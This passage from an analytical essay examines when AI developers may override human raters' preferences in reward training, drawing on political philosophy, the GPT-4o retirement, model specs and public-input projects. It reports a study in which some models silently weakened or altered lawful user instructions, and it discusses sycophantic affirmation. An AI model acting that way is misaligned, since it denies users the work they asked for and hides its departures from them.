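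The Model Spec of October 2026 takes a similar position. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes its warning that a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants risks "paternalism or worse". The model may point out that a user could regret sending an angry email, but it should not treat its prediction of what the user would decide on reflection as the user's decision. These instructions apply to the model during a conversation, but a designer who gives criticism more weight because users would want it on reflection acts on the same kind of prediction, where users can't see it or object.

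*Positive Alignment* (2026) lists individuals, communities, AI companies and democratic institutions as candidates to decide what is good for people, but does not choose among them.

In *Laundering Preferences*, the political theorist Robert Goodin (1986) defended leaving some preferences out of collective decisions. He distinguished input filters, which exclude certain preferences before anyone adds them up, from output filters, which count every preference but restrict the final decision. Deleting votes that punish sound criticism is an input filter, while a gate that withholds reward from reviews lacking sound criticism is closer to an output filter. Goodin argued that respect for people can itself justify laundering preferences in this way, for example when people would rather not have a preference or would not defend it in public. A reviewer who votes for a friendly colleague's weak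 paper might well be embarrassed to give the reason.

Laundering preferences still requires someone to decide which ones people would disown. Infante and colleagues raised the same objection to purified preferences. A designer can reduce the problem by asking people directly. If authors say that their dislike of criticism should not influence how journals review papers, the designer can cite their answer instead of guessing.

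Economists have a related idea that does not depend on what people would disown. In *The Theory of Public Finance*, Richard Musgrave (1959) called needs that a government meets beyond what people would pay for themselves "merit wants". His examples included free education and school lunches. Musgrave accepted that this interferes with consumers' preferences, but argued that an informed group in a democratic community could sometimes be justified in imposing its decision on others. Criticism in a peer review could be a merit want in this sense, with a designer supplying more of it than the recipients would choose.

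An AI company, however, is not a democratic community. Its users can't vote out the people who write a model's reward the way voters can remove a government that subsidises the wrong things. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) accuses AI laboratories of "private, unaccountable sovereignty" because they decide what counts as true and appropriate for a worldwide audience. Companies can reply that their users are free to leave, which is a strong reply for a small reviewing tool with many competitors but a weaker one for an assistant that an employer requires people to use.

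*Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) examines whether such restrictions coerce users. A model that refuses to put gendered language in an email applies standards that its user may reject. Any coercion would come from the people who set the restriction, acting through the model. Whether the restriction coerces anyone depends on the circumstances, presumably including whether the user has a good alternative. On this view, most reward overrides would be hard to call coercive, though they can still be disrespectful or unfair.

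### Fair principles under disagreement

In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, the philosopher Iason Gabriel (2020) starts from the fact that people disagree about morality and will continue to. Gabriel argues that the task is therefore to find fair principles that people can endorse despite their disagreements, not to identify the one true morality and build it into machines. On this view, a designer can't justify an override only by showing that it applies a correct moral view, because it may still be unfair if the people subject to it have no reason to accept it.

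Gabriel discusses three ways to find such principles. The first is to look for an overlapping consensus, meaning principles that people with different beliefs support for their own reasons. The second is to ask which principles people would choose behind a veil of ignorance, without knowing their own position in society. The third is to use social choice theory, which studies how to combine individual views into a collective decision.

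Peer review is a good candidate for the veil of ignorance. Someone who doesn't know whether they will be a paper's author, its editor or a patient whose treatment depends on it has a strong reason to want serious errors found. They would have less reason to insist on bluntness, since polite criticism could protect readers equally well. The veil of ignorance therefore supports overriding raters on the content of criticism, but not to make its tone harsh.

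The veil of ignorance does not determine the size of the weight, though. People behind the veil could agree that sound criticism should count in a review's favour and still disagree about how much clarity to give up for it. They might also agree only because of how the options were described. Social choice could settle the size of the weight, but it requires votes, so the designer must still decide whom to ask and what to ask them.

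### Why following raters is not neutral

Developers who follow the raters and impose no constraints of their own still influence the reward, because they choose the raters, the question, the outputs to compare and, in some systems, the features. For example, Reddit users and Community Alignment's annotators voted in opposite directions on a critical stance, so choosing between those two datasets would in effect decide whether a critical stance gets a positive or negative weight.

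Defenders of following raters can reasonably reply that some procedures respect raters more than others, even though every procedure reflects somebody's choices. A developer who fixes the procedure first can still get a result they dislike. If the developer instead changes any weight they dislike, the raters' views make a difference only when they match the developer's.

Before collecting votes, the designer should state which traits the reward must not penalise, why, and what evidence would change that decision. Adding a constraint after seeing the votes should require stronger evidence, since the designer could have added it only because the result was inconvenient.

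### Three roles compared

The same override can be easy to defend in one product and hard to defend in another.

| | Peer-review tool | Medical adviser | Companion chatbot |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What raters may penalise | Sound criticism | Accurate but worrying advice | Disagreement |
| Who is harmed if it disappears | Mainly readers | Mainly the patient | The user and people close to them |
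| Source of the guideline | Journals and conferences | Medical standards | Mostly the company |
| Override with the strongest case | Credit for confirmed, serious flaws | A gate for urgent warnings | No reward for endorsing false claims |
| What to leave to users | Tone and length | Tone, detail and the final decision | Warmth, personality and style |

The argument for overriding raters to protect third parties is strongest for the peer-review tool. Editors can also adopt the guideline openly, so authors know the standard when they submit a paper. The weak point is that the tool may not be able to tell a serious flaw from an invented one.

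When a medical adviser gives false reassurance, most of the harm falls on the person who wanted it. Overriding raters is then more paternalistic, but not necessarily wrong. Patients can refuse treatment, but they need accurate information to do so, and a doctor who hides a dangerous symptom takes that decision away from them. A designer can therefore override raters who prefer an answer promising that nothing is wrong. But some of these raters would probably also prefer a calm referral over a list of frightening diseases, and medical standards give a designer no reason to overrule that preference.

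Companion chatbots are the hardest case. Their users know what they enjoy, there is no long-established professional standard for the role, and a company that writes its own standard has little claim to know better. Users also aren't wrong to want warmth. The experiments by Cheng and colleagues give designers a reason to discourage unwarranted affirmation but not a warm style, which made no significant difference to people's judgment. A designer could therefore leave warmth alone and stop rewarding the model for telling people they are right when they aren't.

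### The return and retirement of GPT-4o

OpenAI faced a similar conflict over GPT-4o, the model whose flattering update it had withdrawn in April 2025. It removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 that August, but users protested and it quickly restored the model for paying customers. OpenAI later explained that some subscribers had wanted more time to move work such as creative brainstorming to GPT-5, and had preferred GPT-4o's "conversational style and warmth". According to TechBriefly's *OpenAI to retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT next month* (2026), Sam Altman promised "plenty of notice" before any future retirement.

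On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It went ahead despite a campaign under the hashtag #keep4o, though according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, developers could still use the model through the API. OpenAI said that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. It had used the feedback to change the personality of later models and added styles such as "Friendly" and controls for warmth and enthusiasm.

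The 0.1% figure understates how popular the model was among people who could choose it. If only one ChatGPT user in 20 had a paid plan, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those with access. That is still a small minority, but its preference may be strong. These users had also used both models for months, so their choice was better informed than a rater's quick comparison of two answers.

Neither GPT-4o's return nor its retirement clearly tests whether designers may override preferences. The users who demanded its return were a self-selected group of subscribers, not a sample of raters or of everyone the model affected. OpenAI said it retired the model to focus on the models most people used, and a company may do that without claiming to know what its customers should want.

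The episode is more useful as evidence about alternatives to an override. By offering controls for warmth, OpenAI could satisfy part of the demand without restoring whatever flattery came with the old model. Some users evidently didn't find this an adequate replacement, and they may have been attached to the particular model rather than to any trait a setting could reproduce.

### Published standards and their limits

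Designers who override raters should at least publish the override, because people cannot contest one they don't know about. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* describes the values and behaviour that the company wants from its Claude models. Anthropic calls the document the "final authority" on its vision for Claude and aims to make all other guidance and training consistent with it. The constitution would therefore take precedence over a reward fitted to raters if the two conflicted, so by publishing it Anthropic has in effect announced in advance a general commitment to override raters.

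Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026) stresses that the constitution explains the reasons behind the company's intentions. This helps outsiders criticise it, because they can dispute a reason even without access to the training data. Anthropic also promises to report where Claude's behaviour departs from those intentions, and has released the text for anyone to reuse. It notes that some specialised models do not fully fit the constitution.

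Anthropic wrote its document primarily for Claude and chose precision over accessibility. OpenAI says its Model Spec is primarily for human readers, including users and policymakers, and calls it a tool for transparency and accountability. The Model Spec also leaves out most details of how OpenAI trains its models. Users can therefore learn that OpenAI wants its models to avoid sycophancy, but not how often raters preferred sycophantic responses or what the company did about it. A designer who overrides a reward should publish the original fitted weight, the change, its measured effects, and the principle behind it.

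As published standards become common, *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* (Kembery, Lambert and colleagues, 2026) offers developers guidance on writing them. According to the paper, little independent guidance had existed.

### What public input can add

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, tried to involve the public through a project called Collective Constitutional AI. About 1,000 Americans proposed principles for a chatbot and voted on one another's proposals. The resulting constitution overlapped with Anthropic's own by roughly half and put more emphasis on objectivity and accessibility. Participants could write the standard in their own words, which gave them more influence than raters who only choose between two answers.

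The researchers still moderated the proposals, combined similar ones and left out those without broad support. They trained an experimental model on the resulting public constitution, but Anthropic did not adopt all of it for its products. The company later reported adding one principle from the project, about respect for disability rights, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models.

In OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects. They ranked four responses to each prompt by their own preferences and explained their choices. A language model then ranked the same responses according to the Model Spec, and participants agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. The disagreements were mostly over political content, sexual or graphic content, and critiques of pseudoscience or conspiracy theories.

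The 80% agreement is less reassuring than it sounds. Guessing would have produced 50% if OpenAI measured agreement on pairs of responses. The model that applied the Spec was also trained on human preference data, which may partly explain the agreement. OpenAI acknowledges this influence and that a different model might have interpreted the Spec differently.

Where participants disagreed with the Spec, researchers and a reasoning model turned their rankings and explanations into proposed changes. OpenAI's internal reviewers adopted some, deferred others and rejected the rest for reasons of principle or feasibility. They were less likely to adopt changes to the Spec's highest-level rules. Nobody asked the participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant.

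OpenAI kept the final decision partly because participants judged individual responses without considering, for instance, whether a permissive rule could enable political manipulation on a large scale. Designers give the same argument for overriding raters, so the exercise provided evidence about what people wanted but could not settle whether the company was entitled to overrule them. OpenAI also warns that a process with many automated parts may not be legitimate enough.

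Public input would do more to justify an override if participants knew that raters' preferences conflicted with the norms. A designer could show people how authors vote on reviews, what reviewing guidelines require and what readers could lose, and then ask whether the votes or the guidelines should prevail. The designer would also have to say beforehand how much the answer would affect the decision.

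### Choice, appeal and revision

Designers also need less authority to override raters if users can change the result. In its March 2026 account of the Model Spec, OpenAI distinguishes hard rules, which users and developers cannot change, from defaults, which they can. Users can express a preference about tone implicitly, but they have to say explicitly that they want the model to depart from its defaults on truthfulness or objectivity. This requirement is meant to keep such changes visible.

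The October 2026 version of OpenAI's Model Spec keeps most rules as defaults. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* reorganises them around five values, the first of which is faithfulness to human intent. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work subject to both. Constantin's *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (2026) reports that the company has also asked members of the public where they disagree.

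In peer review, this approach would let authors choose a gentle tone or ask for suggestions before criticisms, but not switch off the reporting of serious errors in a review that an editor will rely on. When only the author will read the draft, the argument from third parties mostly no longer applies, and the author could reasonably turn off criticism altogether. User choice therefore works best when the people choosing also bear the consequences.

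Users also need to know when the model has departed from what they asked for. *I Know Better Than You* (AlShikh, 2026) tested 15 models on 145 lawful business requests, such as drafting agreed payment terms, and counted how often they weakened or altered an instruction without mentioning it. Claude Opus 5.5 did so in 42.8% of cases and Claude Fable 5.2 in 29.7%, against an average of 5.8% for the other 13 models. These were departures from users' instructions, not from raters' votes, and the study does not establish what in training caused them. But they show that a published standard may do little to help the user of a particular document, because someone who isn't told that the payment terms were altered has no reason to look for a rule to dispute.

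Finally, people need a way to challenge a standard and get it changed. Buyl and colleagues compare raters with judges, who also apply broad principles to particular cases. Courts develop precedents gradually and can review them, whereas a developer can apply one judgment to millions of conversations at once. OpenAI accepts outside feedback on its Spec, but people within the company approve changes, so critics are appealing to the organisation that made the rule.

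A journal could do better with a reviewing tool by letting authors who think a criticism is false ask an editor outside the tool's design team to check it. The editor would correct individual reviews, and over time the journal would learn how often the criticism that the override rewards is wrong. If it were wrong more often than the designer had allowed for in advance, the journal would have a reason to suspend the override, even if its guideline still called for criticism.
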